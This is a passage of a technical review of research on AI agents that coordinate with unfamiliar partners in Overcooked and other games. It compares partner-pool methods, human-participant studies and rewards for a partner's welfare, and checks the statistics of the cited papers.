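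Researchers have continued to draw training and test partners from the same source. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* tests agents with full and partial views of the kitchen. In both settings, the ten training partners and ten test partners get random event weights from the same distributions. All the learning methods compared use the same training partners, so the overlap doesn't favour any of them. But the results show only how well agents handle new partners whose weights come from the distributions used in training.

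### One adaptive agent or several specialists?

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* is mostly about how to use an existing pool of varied partners. Hidden-Utility Self-Play trains one agent with all the partners in its pool, and such an agent may learn a compromise that works tolerably with most of them.

The paper illustrates this with a guessing game. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. Bob gains 1 point for a correct guess, loses 1 for a wrong guess, and gets 0 if he declines to guess. He then learns the answer, and they play 16 rounds. Each Alice has her own code, and there are 24 possible codes with a different signal for each number. A Bob who guesses without knowing the code is right a quarter of the time and loses half a point per round on average, so an agent can easily get stuck on never guessing. Learning the code earns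 far more points, but the agent has to discover during training that it can do this. In the experiment, a single best response did about as well as the paper's method when the pool was small, but did worse than it as the pool grew.

The method divides the partners into groups and trains a specialist for each group. To measure how similar two training runs A and B are, it swaps their players:

s(A, B) = [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)] / [J(A₁, A₂) + J(B₁, B₂)].

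A₁ and A₂ are the two players trained together in run A, and likewise for B. A value near 1 means swapping players does not reduce performance, and a value near 0 means the two runs are incompatible. A clustering algorithm forms the groups and sets their number. It found three groups in the Large Room kitchen.

During a game, neural networks predict the partner's next meaningful action, such as putting an onion in a particular pot. One network was trained on all the groups, and each of the others was trained on a single group. The agent finds the group whose network's predictions have been closest to the general network's so far and plays as that group's specialist. It can switch specialists at any step.

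The baselines were a single best response to the whole pool, a random choice from the pool, and two other ways of identifying the partner from its play. An oracle that used each test partner's original teammate gave an upper limit. Hidden-Utility Self-Play was not among the baselines, but the single best response resembles its second stage, since both train with partners that have random event weights. Unlike the pool in Hidden-Utility Self-Play, this one has no filter, no partners trained on the task reward alone, and much weaker preference terms.

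The specialists matched or beat the single best response in six of seven layouts when the whole kitchen was visible, and in all seven when only part of it was. Both approaches improved when the pool in Counter Circuit grew from 5 partners to 75, but the specialists improved more. A designer who wants to add many more biased partners to Hidden-Utility Self-Play may therefore need to change the adaptive agent as well.

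The specialists did best when the agent considered the partner's whole history rather than just the last few steps. Using the whole history suits test partners whose policies never change. But if a person gave up on tomatoes halfway through, their earlier actions would be misleading, and a shorter history might work better.

### Partners written as program code

A designer could also describe the partners in words and have a language model write them as programs. In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) ask a model for a wide range of playing styles, such as a cook who specialises in putting onions in pots. The model produces more descriptions than they need, and they then ask it to pick the best ones. Finally, it writes a short program for each chosen style.

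A model that can read images watches each program play and judges whether it follows its description. If the program follows it too rarely, another model diagnoses the problem and the model that wrote the program tries again. The adaptive agent then trains with the finished programs as partners, and more often with those it does badly with.

Teiletche and colleagues tested the agents with four hand-written partners in each of four games. One game is Overcooked, and the others involve meeting at a landmark, collecting food and hunting prey. The baselines were self-play, Fictitious Co-Play, the maximum-entropy method and CoMeDi, which trains each new partner to do well with itself but badly with the existing partners. The baselines did not include Hidden-Utility Self-Play.

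Agents trained with the programs had the highest average score in all four games, although their lead over CoMeDi was within the variation between runs in Overcooked and the landmark game. The Overcooked scores depend heavily on the partner, and they include rewards for intermediate steps, so they aren't comparable with scores that count only deliveries.

| What the test partner does | Program partners | Self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | Maximum entropy | CoMeDi |
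|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts onions in the pot | 36 | 12 | 12 | 17 | 11 |
| Puts onions in and starts the pot, but never serves | 341 | 242 | 150 | 113 | 81 |
| Fetches a dish and serves | 53 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 141 |
| Waits for the soup, then serves | 53 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 112 |

Most of the advantage comes from one partner, and CoMeDi does better with both partners that serve. Teiletche and colleagues found that 20 self-play policies from the training pools, when paired with themselves, spent most of their effort on onions and almost never served. An agent that trains with onion carriers has little reason to carry onions itself, so it is useless to a partner who only serves, which explains the zeros.

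This is similar to the onion-soup problem in Distant Tomato, except that the pool lacks partners who do a particular job instead of partners who make a particular recipe. It also makes the baselines rather weak, since self-play pairs deliver soup regularly in other Overcooked experiments. The result is good evidence that a pool needs partners who do different jobs, but it doesn't show that programs supply them better than preference terms would. Hidden-Utility Self-Play would have been an especially useful baseline because its event weights can penalise deliveries or reward picking up dishes.

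Teiletche and colleagues made one direct comparison between programs and rewards. Both groups of partners were based on the same descriptions, but for one group the language model wrote a reward function and reinforcement learning produced the behaviour. The table shows how often the partners followed their descriptions in situations that the language model had not used to improve them.

| Game | Program | Trained on a written reward |
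|---|---|---|
| Collecting food | 61% | 13% |
| Overcooked | 63% | 41% |
| Meeting at a landmark | 67% | 49% |
| Hunting prey | 74% | 71% |
| Average | 66% | 43% |

Agents trained with the programs also scored higher with the test partners in every game. Writing a program took about 8 seconds, compared with 48 minutes to train a partner on a reward.

When a reward is meant to produce a particular behaviour, a trained partner may find some other way to earn the points. This matters less for Hidden-Utility Self-Play, which doesn't need partners to match a description, so one that behaves unexpectedly can still be useful. But if a designer wants a partner who cooks only tomatoes, writing a program is quicker and more reliable.

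The test may also favour programs for the same reason that ZSC-Eval may favour Hidden-Utility Self-Play. The test partners are hand-written rules, and training partners written as code probably resemble them more than neural networks do. Teiletche and colleagues hid the test behaviours from the language model, which prevents direct copying but not this general likeness. They haven't yet tested the agents with people.

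Their experiment on pool size is useful however the partners are made. They kept eight places in the Overcooked pool and filled them with between one and eight different programs. With only one or two programs, every agent failed almost completely with at least one test partner. The worst-case score rose sharply at three programs. Adding a fourth raised the average score by 34%, and adding more brought little further gain. A few partners with clearly different roles are evidently enough for a simple kitchen, though a kitchen with several recipes would presumably need more.

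### Varying the kitchen as well as the partner

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* varies both the partners and the environment. Its method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, trains six self-play agents across many randomly generated kitchens and saves a copy of each at an early, middle and late stage. The adaptive agent then trains with these saved copies as partners in varied kitchens. It also learns to predict the next state of the game, and to do this well it has to anticipate what its partner will do.

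The baselines were self-play, Fictitious Co-Play, the maximum-entropy method, CoMeDi, PACE (which rewards the agent for identifying its partner), and Cross-Environment Cooperation (which trains a single self-play agent in varied kitchens). They again did not include Hidden-Utility Self-Play.

Cross-Environment Co-Play had the best average in cross-play on the five original Overcooked layouts, even though it had never trained on them and the single-kitchen methods had trained on each one. It also did best with human proxies. In 100 other new kitchens, Cross-Environment Co-Play beat Cross-Environment Cooperation, and the single-kitchen methods failed. In a simpler game where two agents must meet at the same goal, Cross-Environment Cooperation earned only about half as much when both the partner and the goal locations were new.

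The researchers also recruited 73 people, each of whom played one game with each of six methods in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Cross-Environment Co-Play earned the highest average score in both kitchens, and participants rated it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others.

An unusually diverse set of partners doesn't seem to explain these results. The researchers measured how much the members of each pool disagreed about what to do in the same situation. Their pool scored 0.30, close to Fictitious Co-Play's 0.31 and below the maximum-entropy method's 0.34 and CoMeDi's 0.43. Training in many kitchens probably helps in part because the agent sees more kinds of situation, which would fit Gessler and colleagues' finding that unfamiliar states cause much of the trouble in Overcooked. The prediction task also helped, since cross-play scores fell without it.

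The agent did learn something about its partners. A simple classifier could predict from the agent's internal state whether a partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and its accuracy rose as the game went on. The agent also used this information. In one Coordination Ring situation, it held an onion while the nearer pot needed two more onions and the farther pot needed one. It tended to use the nearer pot with a skilled partner, who could add the last onion, and to finish the farther pot itself with an unskilled one.

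But these partners differ only in skill and convention, because they all train on the task reward. A new floor plan can change which soup is quickest to make, so varied kitchens might produce some partners that cook tomato soup, but only where it is the quickest option.

A designer could also give some of the partners preference terms and train them across many kitchens. The adaptive agent would then have to handle a partner with unfamiliar preferences in an unfamiliar kitchen. This could be hard to learn, since the researchers note that an earlier attempt to combine varied partners with varied kitchens did not perform well with standard networks.

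## Experiments with human participants

Yu and colleagues also tested their agents with 60 volunteers because a person, unlike a script, can give up on tomatoes, work around a bad teammate or do both cooks' jobs. Two later teams ran human studies of other ways to build and use a partner pool, and one of them trained its practice partners with preference terms.

### Free play and scored games

The volunteers, aged 18 to 30, answered an advertisement on a public platform. Over 90% had never played Overcooked. Yu and colleagues assigned 12 people to each of five kitchens. They played in a web browser with four agents, one trained with Hidden-Utility Self-Play and one with each of the three rival methods.

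In the first stage, people played freely with the agents for as long as they liked, then commented on them and ranked them by helpfulness. In the second stage, they tried to score as many points as possible in 24 games, three with each agent in each of the two positions. The scored games give people a reason to set aside the preferences they can follow in free play.

Yu and colleagues inserted seven idle steps before each of the agent's moves, because people in earlier trials had felt uncomfortable with a much faster partner and could add little to the score. Slowing the agent makes the person's choices matter more, but it also creates a difference in speed that the agents did not encounter in training, where their partners moved as fast as they did. A slow agent also blocks narrow passages for longer.

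### Higher scores in two kitchens

The table shows the average score in the second stage, giving equal weight to the two positions.

| Kitchen | Fictitious Co-Play | Maximum entropy | Trajectory diversity | Hidden-Utility Self-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 330.3 | 327.0 | 323.9 | 327.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 182.9 | 188.5 | 180.8 | 187.2 |
| Counter Circuit | 123.0 | 135.7 | 108.8 | 156.6 |
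| Distant Tomato | 335.9 | 327.9 | 321.6 | 318.8 |
| Many Orders | 316.8 | 320.6 | 323.5 | 382.5 |

Hidden-Utility Self-Play has a clear lead of about one soup per game in Counter Circuit and a larger lead in Many Orders. It has no advantage in the other three kitchens.

Yu and colleagues say there was no room for improvement in Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring because every method had reached the highest possible score. This is doubtful because an average can equal the maximum only if every game reaches it, and scores in Asymmetric Advantages typically varied by 35 to 49 points from game to game.

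In Counter Circuit, the gain seems to come from passing onions over the middle counter. Only the agent trained with Hidden-Utility Self-Play could do this from either side, fetching onions at the bottom or collecting them at the top. It wasn't perfect, because when it started at the bottom, it tended to pass three onions and then walk round to the top, as Yu and colleagues note on their project page.

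In Many Orders, the agent collected an average of 5.6 soups per game from the middle pot, compared with 2.0 for the best rival. Most participants said the other agents used only the pot in front of them and ignored the middle one, even when they themselves were trying to use it.

Passing onions and using a third pot help even a person with no unusual preferences who only wants points. Agents may have learned these skills indirectly from their biased partners. For example, a partner that earns points for picking up onions and nothing for cooking them may leave onions on the counters, and an agent that trains with it can learn to use them. If this explanation is right, preference terms help partly by putting the kitchen into more varied states, but Yu and colleagues didn't test it.

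Tests with human proxies did not predict which kitchen would favor Hidden-Utility Self-Play with people. Its small lead in Asymmetric Advantages disappeared with human participants, while in Counter Circuit, where it had no lead with the proxies, it showed a 21-point gain.

### People who prefer tomatoes

Distant Tomato is the kitchen that best fits the argument for preference terms, and there Hidden-Utility Self-Play had the lowest average score of the four methods. The 17-point gap to Fictitious Co-Play could easily be chance, since scores varied by around 60 to 80 points from game to game. But the agent clearly did not score higher, even though its behaviour was closer to what Yu and colleagues wanted:

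| Average per game in Distant Tomato | Fictitious Co-Play | Maximum entropy | Trajectory diversity | Hidden-Utility Self-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong ingredients the agent added to a pot with tomatoes in it | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Tomatoes the agent correctly added to such a pot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Score when the person preferred onions | 343.7 | 325.1 | 334.7 | 340.3 |

The agent trained with Hidden-Utility Self-Play helped with tomato soups already under way, which the other agents never did. It also made about half as many wrong placements as they did.

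However, wrong placements were rare with every agent. A spoiled soup loses 20 points, so 0.4 wrong placements per game lose about 8 points, plus the time spent on the ruined pot. Halving them saves about 4 points. The rivals had delivered about one soup per game with the tomato script, but people told to score as high as possible evidently didn't behave much like that script.

Helping with tomatoes may even have lowered the score. The agent averaged 340.3 with people who preferred onions and 318.8 overall, so it must have scored considerably lower in its other games. Yu and colleagues don't report how many other games there were, but if they made up a quarter of the total, the agent averaged about 254 in them. The same calculation gives about 313 for Fictitious Co-Play.

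One possible reason is that people responded differently to the two agents. Suppose someone starts a tomato soup. A helpful agent fetches more tomatoes, and the pair makes 12 tomato soups for 240 points. A stubborn agent ruins the first pot, so the person switches to onions and the pair makes 16 onion soups for 320 points. The stubborn agent earns the higher score, although the person may have enjoyed the game much less.

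A biased training partner keeps its preference whatever the agent does, so the agent raises the score by accommodating it. Real people may be willing to compromise, in which case the agent could instead keep cooking onions until the person joins in. An agent that has practised only with partners who never compromise can't learn when that would work.

Yu and colleagues recognise that people told to score highly may adapt to the agent, and that the score may not fully reflect how well an agent helps someone who prefers a less efficient plan. They treat human feedback as the more fundamental measure. The researchers could also pay some participants extra for each tomato soup. They would then know what each participant wanted and could report how much of it that person got, separately from the game's score.

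### How people ranked the agents

To compare agents A and B, Yu and colleagues subtracted the share of people who ranked B higher from the share who ranked A higher. If 9 of the 12 people in a kitchen preferred A and 3 preferred B, the result would be 50 percentage points in favour of A.

By this measure, people strongly preferred Hidden-Utility Self-Play to every competing method in four of the five kitchens. One of the four was Distant Tomato, where participants commonly agreed that it was the best partner even though its average score in the second stage was lower. This is probably the study's best evidence that preference terms make agents more pleasant to work with when people have their own preferences.

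The exception was Coordination Ring, where people ranked the maximum-entropy agent first and the Hidden-Utility Self-Play agent second. This is surprising, because their main complaint in that kitchen was that the players kept blocking each other, and Yu and colleagues say that only the Hidden-Utility Self-Play agent could make way. The Fictitious Co-Play and trajectory-diversity agents tended to take a plate as soon as the pot was full and wait beside it. They wouldn't move aside for someone trying to get past, or take a detour when their own route to the dishes was blocked. Either people also cared about something else, or making way mattered less to them than their comments suggest.

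With 12 people per kitchen, even a fairly one-sided ranking can arise by chance. If people had no preference between two agents, a split of 9 to 3 or wider would happen about 15% of the time, and 10 to 2 or wider about 4% of the time. The agreement across four kitchens is more convincing than the ranking in any one of them.

Wang and colleagues found that ZSC-Eval's rankings agreed with those from games with people, which is useful but limited support for a test built from preference terms. Two rankings of a few methods can have the same order even when the gaps between methods differ in size. A test can also rank agents correctly even if its partners don't behave much like people, because some agents, such as those trained with plain self-play, may do badly with almost any unfamiliar partner.

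### How certain the gains are

If all 12 people in a kitchen finished their games, each agent's average score in one position comes from 36 games. In Counter Circuit, the agent trained with Hidden-Utility Self-Play scored 158.0 in the first position, and the maximum-entropy agent scored 136.9. The standard deviation across games was about 28 points. If all the games were independent, the standard error of the difference is 6.6 points, so the 21-point lead is more than three standard errors.

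That calculation is too generous, because one person's three games with the same agent are likely to be similar. At the other extreme, if the three games gave no more information than one, the standard error would be about 11 and the lead just under two standard errors. Under the same assumption, the 62-point lead in the first position in Many Orders would still be about three standard errors. The gain in Many Orders is therefore fairly secure, and the gain in Counter Circuit is likely but less certain.

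A better analysis would compare each person's scores across the different agents, which would remove the effect of differences in skill between people. Yu and colleagues call the Counter Circuit result significant but don't report a statistical test. They also don't mention randomising the order of the agents, which matters because people who are new to a game usually improve as they play.

Training adds further uncertainty because each method can produce quite different agents from different random seeds, and participants seem to have played with only one agent per method. More games with the same four agents would make the comparison between them more precise, but would not show whether training new agents with each method would give the same result.

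Some data also seems to be missing. Scores in the onion-only kitchens are multiples of 20, so 36 of them can't average 158.0. The reported split of 28.6% women and 71.4% men is also impossible with 60 participants. A few missing games wouldn't matter much, but we can't tell how many are missing or whether some agents are missing more than others.

The table of human scores probably contains an error as well. For the second position in Asymmetric Advantages, it gives both trajectory diversity and Hidden-Utility Self-Play an average of 318.8 and a spread of 48.97. The averages could match by chance, but the spreads are unlikely to also match to two decimal places. Most likely, someone copied one entry into the other row, but the paper gives no way to tell which entry is correct. This affects the average of 327.4 for Hidden-Utility Self-Play in that kitchen, but not the gains in Counter Circuit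 and Many Orders.

### Partners from a generative model

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, take an existing set of partners and use it to create many more. Their method, GAMMA, uses a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks that learn to compress data and reconstruct it. The first network, the encoder, turns a record of play into a short list of numbers, z, that describes the player's style. The second, the decoder, uses z and the game so far to predict the player's next action. Training maximises

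E[Σₜ log p(aₜ | z, history)] − β · KL(q(z | τ) ‖ N(0, I)),

where τ is the record of play, aₜ is the player's action at step t and q is the encoder's estimate of z. The first part rewards accurate predictions. The second keeps the styles close to a standard normal distribution, and β sets how strongly it does so.

To create a new partner, Liang and colleagues draw z from that normal distribution and use the decoder to generate the partner's actions. The adaptive agent trains with a new partner in every game. If the records include a cook who mostly fetches onions and one who mostly serves, the decoder may also produce cooks who split their time between the two jobs.

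Liang and colleagues recruited 80 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and tested nine kinds of agent in random order. Each game lasted 60 seconds. For each method, they trained five agents and chose one at random for each game, so the results depend less on a single lucky training run. They used Counter Circuit and a new version of it, Multi-Strategy Counter, where players can make onion or tomato soup and the wrong ingredient can ruin a dish.

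The table shows the average score when the adaptive agent trained directly with each source of partners, and when it trained with partners generated from that source. CoMeDi is the method that trains partners to do badly with one another.

| Source of partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, generated | Multi-Strategy Counter, direct | Multi-Strategy Counter, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
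| Fictitious Co-Play | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| Maximum entropy | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Recorded human play | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
| Maximum entropy and recorded human play | – | 91.1 | – | 93.1 |

Generated partners improved the average in seven of the eight direct comparisons. Neither the improvement for the maximum-entropy pool in Counter Circuit nor the decline for recorded human play in Multi-Strategy Counter was statistically significant.

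For the last row, Liang and colleagues used human data to adjust a model that had first learned from the maximum-entropy pool. They encoded the human games, found the average z and drew partners from around it. They also trained the networks further on those games. The resulting agent scored highest in both kitchens, but in Multi-Strategy Counter its lead over the agent trained directly with an imitation of human players was not significant.

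In the text, they report gains of 60% and 43% over the best earlier methods. But their table gives gains of about 20% in Counter Circuit, where the best earlier method scored 76.2, and 9% in Multi-Strategy Counter, where it scored 85.3.

The reported standard errors also look too small. If each soup earns the usual 20 points, an agent's average score of 26.2 implies a standard deviation of at least 9 points across games. A standard error of 0.96 would require more than 90 games with that agent, but the study had only 80 participants. Some people may have played several games with the same agent, but those games would not be independent. The gains for Fictitious Co-Play are too large for this to matter, but the closer comparisons should be read with more caution.

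This study did not test Hidden-Utility Self-Play, and none of its partners had preference terms. The results do show that other ways of widening a pool of partners can help agents cooperate with people, and that a generator depends on the pool it learns from. In Multi-Strategy Counter, the CoMeDi pool contained no strategies that used tomatoes. A partner who makes tomato soup can ruin a game with one who makes onion soup, and CoMeDi's training avoids partners that leave each other in a hopeless position. The generator learned only from onion cooks, so it didn't produce tomato cooks either, and the agent trained with it scored just 34.7.

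A preference term could supply the missing cook, and the generator could then generate styles between that cook and the others. The strong result for recorded human play in the same kitchen suggests also using human data to estimate how common each preference is before drawing the weights.

Liang and colleagues also found that an agent's score and its ratings from participants can differ. CoMeDi's agent received high ratings in Counter Circuit despite a middling score. In Multi-Strategy Counter, people rated the agent trained with partners generated from human play above the one trained directly with the imitation, even though it scored lower. Scores rose as people played more games, so each result partly reflects how well the person had learned to play. People who liked the agents trained with generated partners often said that these agents adapted. One participant began putting spare onions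 on the counter to save trips and noticed the agent doing the same.

### Inferring a partner's type

In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) also learn a generator from records of play, but their agent, TALENTS, tries to identify its partner's type during the game. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) gives a longer account of the same method. Both papers report 119 participants and identical test statistics, so they describe the same human study.

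According to the longer paper, the partners used for the human study all had preference terms in their rewards. There were nine preferences in three groups of three, covering actions such as washing plates, delivering dishes and taking rice from the dispenser. For each preference, a partner either gained or lost points for the action. This gave eight combinations per group, or 24 partners in total. Each partner trained with its own best response.

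A variational autoencoder then learned to predict the players' next 50 actions from the previous 50. A clustering algorithm grouped the resulting styles into types, and the adaptive agent trained with partners generated from each type. During training, the agent received its partner's type and learned to adjust the probabilities of its actions in response.

With a new partner, the agent has to work out the type for itself. It starts with equal weights on all K types. Each time the partner acts, type c has a loss ℓ_c = −log p(a | z_c, o), where a is the action, o is what the agent observed and z_c is a style drawn from that type. The loss is small when the type predicted the action well. The weights then change in two steps:

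w̃_c = w_c · exp(−ηℓ_c), divided by the sum over all types;

new w_c = (1 − α) · w̃_c + α / K.

The first step moves weight towards types that predict well. The second takes a share α of the total and spreads it equally among all types, so no type's weight can fall to nearly zero. The agent responds to whichever type has the most weight.

The sharing step lets the agent recover when its partner changes strategy. Suppose there are two types, onion cook and tomato cook, and each action is twice as likely under the right type as under the wrong one. With the published settings, η = 0.2 and α = 0.4, an agent that has watched 100 onion actions switches to the tomato type after two tomato actions, whereas without sharing it would need more than 100. But two mistaken tomato actions by an onion cook could also make the agent switch.

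The researchers tested such a change in simulation by switching to a partner with a different preference halfway through a 2,400-step game. The version without sharing couldn't update its belief and earned less in the second half. This result is relevant to a weakness in Hidden-Utility Self-Play, whose biased partners keep the same reward throughout a game. However, the test replaced one fixed partner with another, whereas people usually change strategy for a reason, often in response to what the agent has just done. The study with people did not include a planned change of strategy.

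Li and colleagues used a more demanding version of Overcooked with two recipes, three cooking stations and time limits on orders. Participants from Prolific and a similar platform were each given one of three kitchens, where they played a four-minute game with each of three agents in random order: TALENTS, a GAMMA agent and a single best response to the pool. The researchers limited how often the agents could act so that the agents played at roughly human speed. After each game, participants rated their workload and how much they trusted the agent, among other things.

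TALENTS scored significantly higher than both other agents (F(2, 166) = 5.76, p = 0.003). People also rated their teamwork with it as more fluent than with the single best response, and they trusted it more. These two differences were significant, but the evidence for them was weaker (p = 0.02 and p = 0.04 for the overall tests). The researchers removed inactive players and people who failed attention checks. Judging from the statistical tests, about 86 of the 119 participants remained in the analysis of scores and about 64 in the analysis of ratings.

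This study gives more evidence about how to use partners with preferences than about whether to include them, because no participants played with agents trained on a pool without preference terms. Of the three agents, the single best response is closest to Hidden-Utility Self-Play, since it trains one policy against a pool of partners with preferences. Its lower score suggests that such a pool can be more useful when the agent explicitly tracks the partner's type. But the pool had no partners trained on the task reward alone, and the training details differed, so we can't conclude that TALENTS would beat the agent from Yu and colleagues' study.

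The simulations in the longer paper do vary the pool. The table shows scores with 12 unfamiliar partners whose rewards included preference terms, averaged with equal weight across four kitchens.

| Agent | Fictitious Co-Play pool | Maximum-entropy pool | Pool with preference terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| TALENTS | 494 | 491 | 547 |
| GAMMA | 397 | 415 | 381 |
| Single best response | 284 | 316 | 411 |

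Preference terms in the pool helped TALENTS and helped the single best response even more. They didn't help GAMMA, so their value depends on how the agent uses the pool. The test partners came from the same family as the preference-trained pool, which gives that pool an advantage that might not carry over to people.

TALENTS also has a weakness in Forced Coordination, where the single best response beat it with all three pools. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* suggests that generated partners are often unskilled or uncooperative, so in a kitchen where every soup needs both cooks, the agent earns too few rewards to learn the job well. Training then makes this worse by more often choosing partners with whom the agent does badly. Partners with strong preferences pose the same risk in any kitchen where the agent can't make up for what its partner refuses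 to do.

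## Rewarding the agent itself for what its partner wants

The adaptive agent in Hidden-Utility Self-Play learns to help with tomato soup only when helping raises the score. A designer who also cares about what the partner wants can add the partner's goals to the agent's own reward:

R_agent = R_own + λ · R_partner.

R_own is the task reward in a cooperative game, or the agent's own score in a game where players score separately. R_partner measures how well the partner achieves their goals, and λ is the weight on R_partner. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses a similar weight, ranging from −1 to 1. At 1, an agent values others' welfare as much as its own, at 0 it ignores their welfare, and at −1 it gains from harming them.

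### When the weight changes the agent's choice

Suppose an agent and its partner are about to make one soup. Onion soup earns 20 points and tomato soup earns 12. The partner likes cooking tomatoes, which the designer values at 10 points, but it will help make whichever soup the agent starts.

| λ | Agent's reward for onion soup | Agent's reward for tomato soup | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
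| 0 | 20 | 12 | Onion |
| 0.5 | 20 | 17 | Onion |
| 1 | 20 | 22 | Tomato |
| 2 | 20 | 32 | Tomato |

The agent's choice changes at λ = 0.8. If the partner refused to cook onions, the agent would choose tomatoes even at λ = 0, because starting an onion soup would earn nothing. The extra term therefore matters most with people who are willing to compromise. The biased partners in Hidden-Utility Self-Play also represent these people worst.

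The value of λ at which the agent switches to tomatoes depends on how the designer measures enjoyment. If cooking tomatoes is worth 5 points to the partner instead of 10, λ has to reach 1.6, and the game doesn't determine which number is right. The switch also depends on whether R_partner includes the shared score. A partner who cares about points as well as tomatoes gets 20 from onion soup and 22 from tomato soup. The agent then compares 20 + 20λ with 12 + 22λ and chooses tomatoes only if λ is above 4.

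### Regard for another player's payoff

Agents with some regard for others can be more popular, as McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) found in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*. They trained agents on the reward

U = r_own · cos θ + r_other · sin θ,

where r_own is the agent's own reward and r_other is the average reward of the other players. Apart from the overall scale, this is the general form with λ = tan θ. Selfish agents had θ = 0°, and considerate agents had θ = 45°, which weights both rewards equally.

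The game was Coins, in which two players of different colours collect coins of those colours in a small room. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but taking one of the other player's colour also makes the other player lose 2 points. The agent's reward for taking the other player's coin is therefore 1 − 2λ, which is 1 at λ = 0 and −1 at λ = 1.

The agents trained by self-play, with no model of human behaviour. The selfish agents never learned to avoid the other player's coins, and their combined score stayed near zero. The considerate agents collected fewer coins but learned to avoid the other player's, which raised the combined score. McKee and colleagues also made a clumsy version of each agent by replacing half its moves with random ones.

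They then ran three studies with 501 people in total. In two of them, participants played with all four agents, rated how warm and competent each seemed, and said which of two agents they preferred. In the third, each person played one round with one agent, then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. The table shows how well two kinds of information accounted for these preferences, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scales differ slightly between studies, so the figures are best compared within a row.

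| Study | People | What they reported or chose | Explained by their score | Explained by warmth and competence ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | Preferred agent | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 99 | Preferred agent, in a version where nobody could lose points | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 301 | Same agent again, or playing alone | 0.10 | 0.24 |

People rated the considerate agents much warmer and preferred them. They also preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the skilled selfish one, presumably because it was worse at taking their coins.

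Self-interest is part of the explanation, since participants earned money for each point and lost fewer points with considerate agents. Warmth ratings still predicted preferences when McKee and colleagues took the score into account. But people rated an agent's warmth just after playing with it, so someone who had enjoyed the game may have given a high rating for that reason. The evidence that θ changes what people prefer is stronger, because the experiment varied θ directly.

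Being considerate can also make an agent easy to exploit. Some participants said they had taken coins from the considerate agents because it was easy, and that they felt bad about it.

Another limit of weighting the partner's reward is that, at λ = 1, an agent is indifferent between 20 points for one player and 10 for each. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) therefore combines a weight on others' rewards with a preference for fairness. *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026) uses a narrower term, which penalises an agent only when its own risky choice leaves the partner with less than the gamble's average payoff. For example, if a gamble gives the partner either 30 or 10 points, with an average of 20, the agent is penalised when the partner gets 10 but receives no bonus when the partner gets 30.

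### Changing the weight in a negotiation

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) varied the weight directly in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*. In their game, Deal or No Deal, two players divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls). Each player has private values for the items, worth at most 10 points in total. The players exchange messages, then each submit a list of what they want. If the lists don't match up, both get nothing.

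If X and Y are the values of the items the two players receive, the first player's reward is X + λY and the second's is Y + λX. Liao and colleagues trained models with λ at 0, 1 and −1. They started from GPT-3.5, a language model far weaker than current ones, and had it play 500 games with a copy of itself. They kept the dialogues with above-average rewards, trained the model further on them, and repeated this for up to ten rounds.

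They then recruited 60 people online, who played 1,175 games with models trained at λ = 0 and λ = 1.

| Weight | With a copy, before training | With a copy, after | With people, before | With people, best round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| λ = 1 | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |

The two rows use different scales, because the reward at λ = 1 includes both players' items. The 11.6 points come to 5.8 per player, only a little more than 4.9. In the λ = 1 games, the people were also playing for the combined score, so the comparison can't show what happens when a model rewarded for both players' items plays with a person who is playing only for their own score.

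Most of the improvement came from reaching agreements more often. In games with people, the share that ended in a deal rose from 13% to 77% at λ = 0 and from 33% to 64% at λ = 1. Among the λ = 0 games with people that ended in a deal, scores did not rise with training. Liao and colleagues conclude that the models mainly learned to follow the rules and stop inventing items, rather than to negotiate better.

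The score of 11.6 is also a peak. Scores with people at λ = 1 started to fall before the tenth round, and the 64% agreement rate was measured after that round. The highest possible average in self-play at λ = 1 is 15 points, so if the games with people were similar, the model was earning at most about 9.6 points when it agreed with them 64% of the time.

At λ = −1, the model was so bad at reaching deals with people in early trials that Liao and colleagues tested it only against GPT-4, where it didn't improve. This is unsurprising, because at λ = −1 a player who would score lower than its partner gets more reward by refusing the deal.

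The models' conversations grew longer at λ = 1, where the models often told each other exactly what each item was worth to them, and shorter at λ = 0. An agent-side term is much easier to use when partners can state their preferences than in Overcooked, where the agent has to infer them from its partner's moves alone.

### Helping players in Honor of Kings

In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested an agent-side reward term in Honor of Kings, a commercial online battle game between two teams of five. In their tests, one person played with four agents against a fixed team.

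They first asked 30 experienced players what they wanted from a game. A high "MVP score", which reflects individual performance, got more votes than winning. The other popular goals were taking part in team fights, having highlights such as multiple kills, and collecting resources. Gao and colleagues turned these four goals into a reward, G_H, and trained the agent to maximise

E[G + α · G_H],

where G is the total task reward and α does the job of λ. The training partner was not a copy of the agent. It was a fixed model that had learned from human play and performed at the level of the top 1% of players.

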